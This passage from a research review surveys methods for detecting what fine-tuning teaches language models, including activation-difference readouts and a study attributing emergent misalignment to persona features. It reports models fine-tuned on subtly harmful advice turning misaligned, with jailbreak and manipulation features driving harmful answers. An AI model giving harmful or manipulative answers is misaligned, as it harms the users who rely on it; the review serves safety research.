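A simpler score that leaves out y′ sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes, but did best on a collection of real conversations. Fine-tuning on all of these conversations raised a model's harmfulness score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on the 5 per cent that looked safest gave a score of 0.8, and the model followed instructions just as well.

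Persona vectors seem to last through training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors from early pretraining checkpoints could still steer the finished model. This doesn't test how well the vectors predict a dataset's effect. Persona vectors also cover only the traits that researchers think to look for.

### Comparing internals before and after training

Comparing a model's activations before and after training can help identify what it learned without a list of traits to check. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a method that runs both versions of a model on 10,000 unrelated texts, averages the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens, and translates the averages into words. For a Qwen model that had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers, the words included "cat"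 and "kitty".

The researchers gave such results for 33 fine-tuned models to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each had been trained for. It did more than twice as well on the broad purpose as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better on specific details. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. The researchers suspect the trace comes from overfitting to narrow data, in which case the method may reveal much less about a broad training run.

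A before-and-after comparison also picks up harmless changes, such as greater familiarity with medical vocabulary. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares models fine-tuned on subtly harmful advice with models fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, so that changes that come from the field alone should cancel out. Features related to jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation were more active in the models trained on harmful advice.

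The researchers strengthened selected features one at a time in well-behaved models to find out which ones affected behaviour. About a fifth caused harmful answers, one of them in 62 per cent of responses. How much a feature had shifted did not predict how strongly it affected behaviour, so the feature that shifted most may have little to do with the behaviour that worries a developer.

Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features. Fine-tuning on the human-written documents they found did not reliably make models misaligned. When a language model rewrote the same content as questions and answers, fine-tuning on the result did make models misaligned, even models other than the one that wrote it. The two datasets differed in both format and author, and the researchers used only one random seed. Repeated runs with human-written answers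 to the same questions would show whether the format or the author made the difference.
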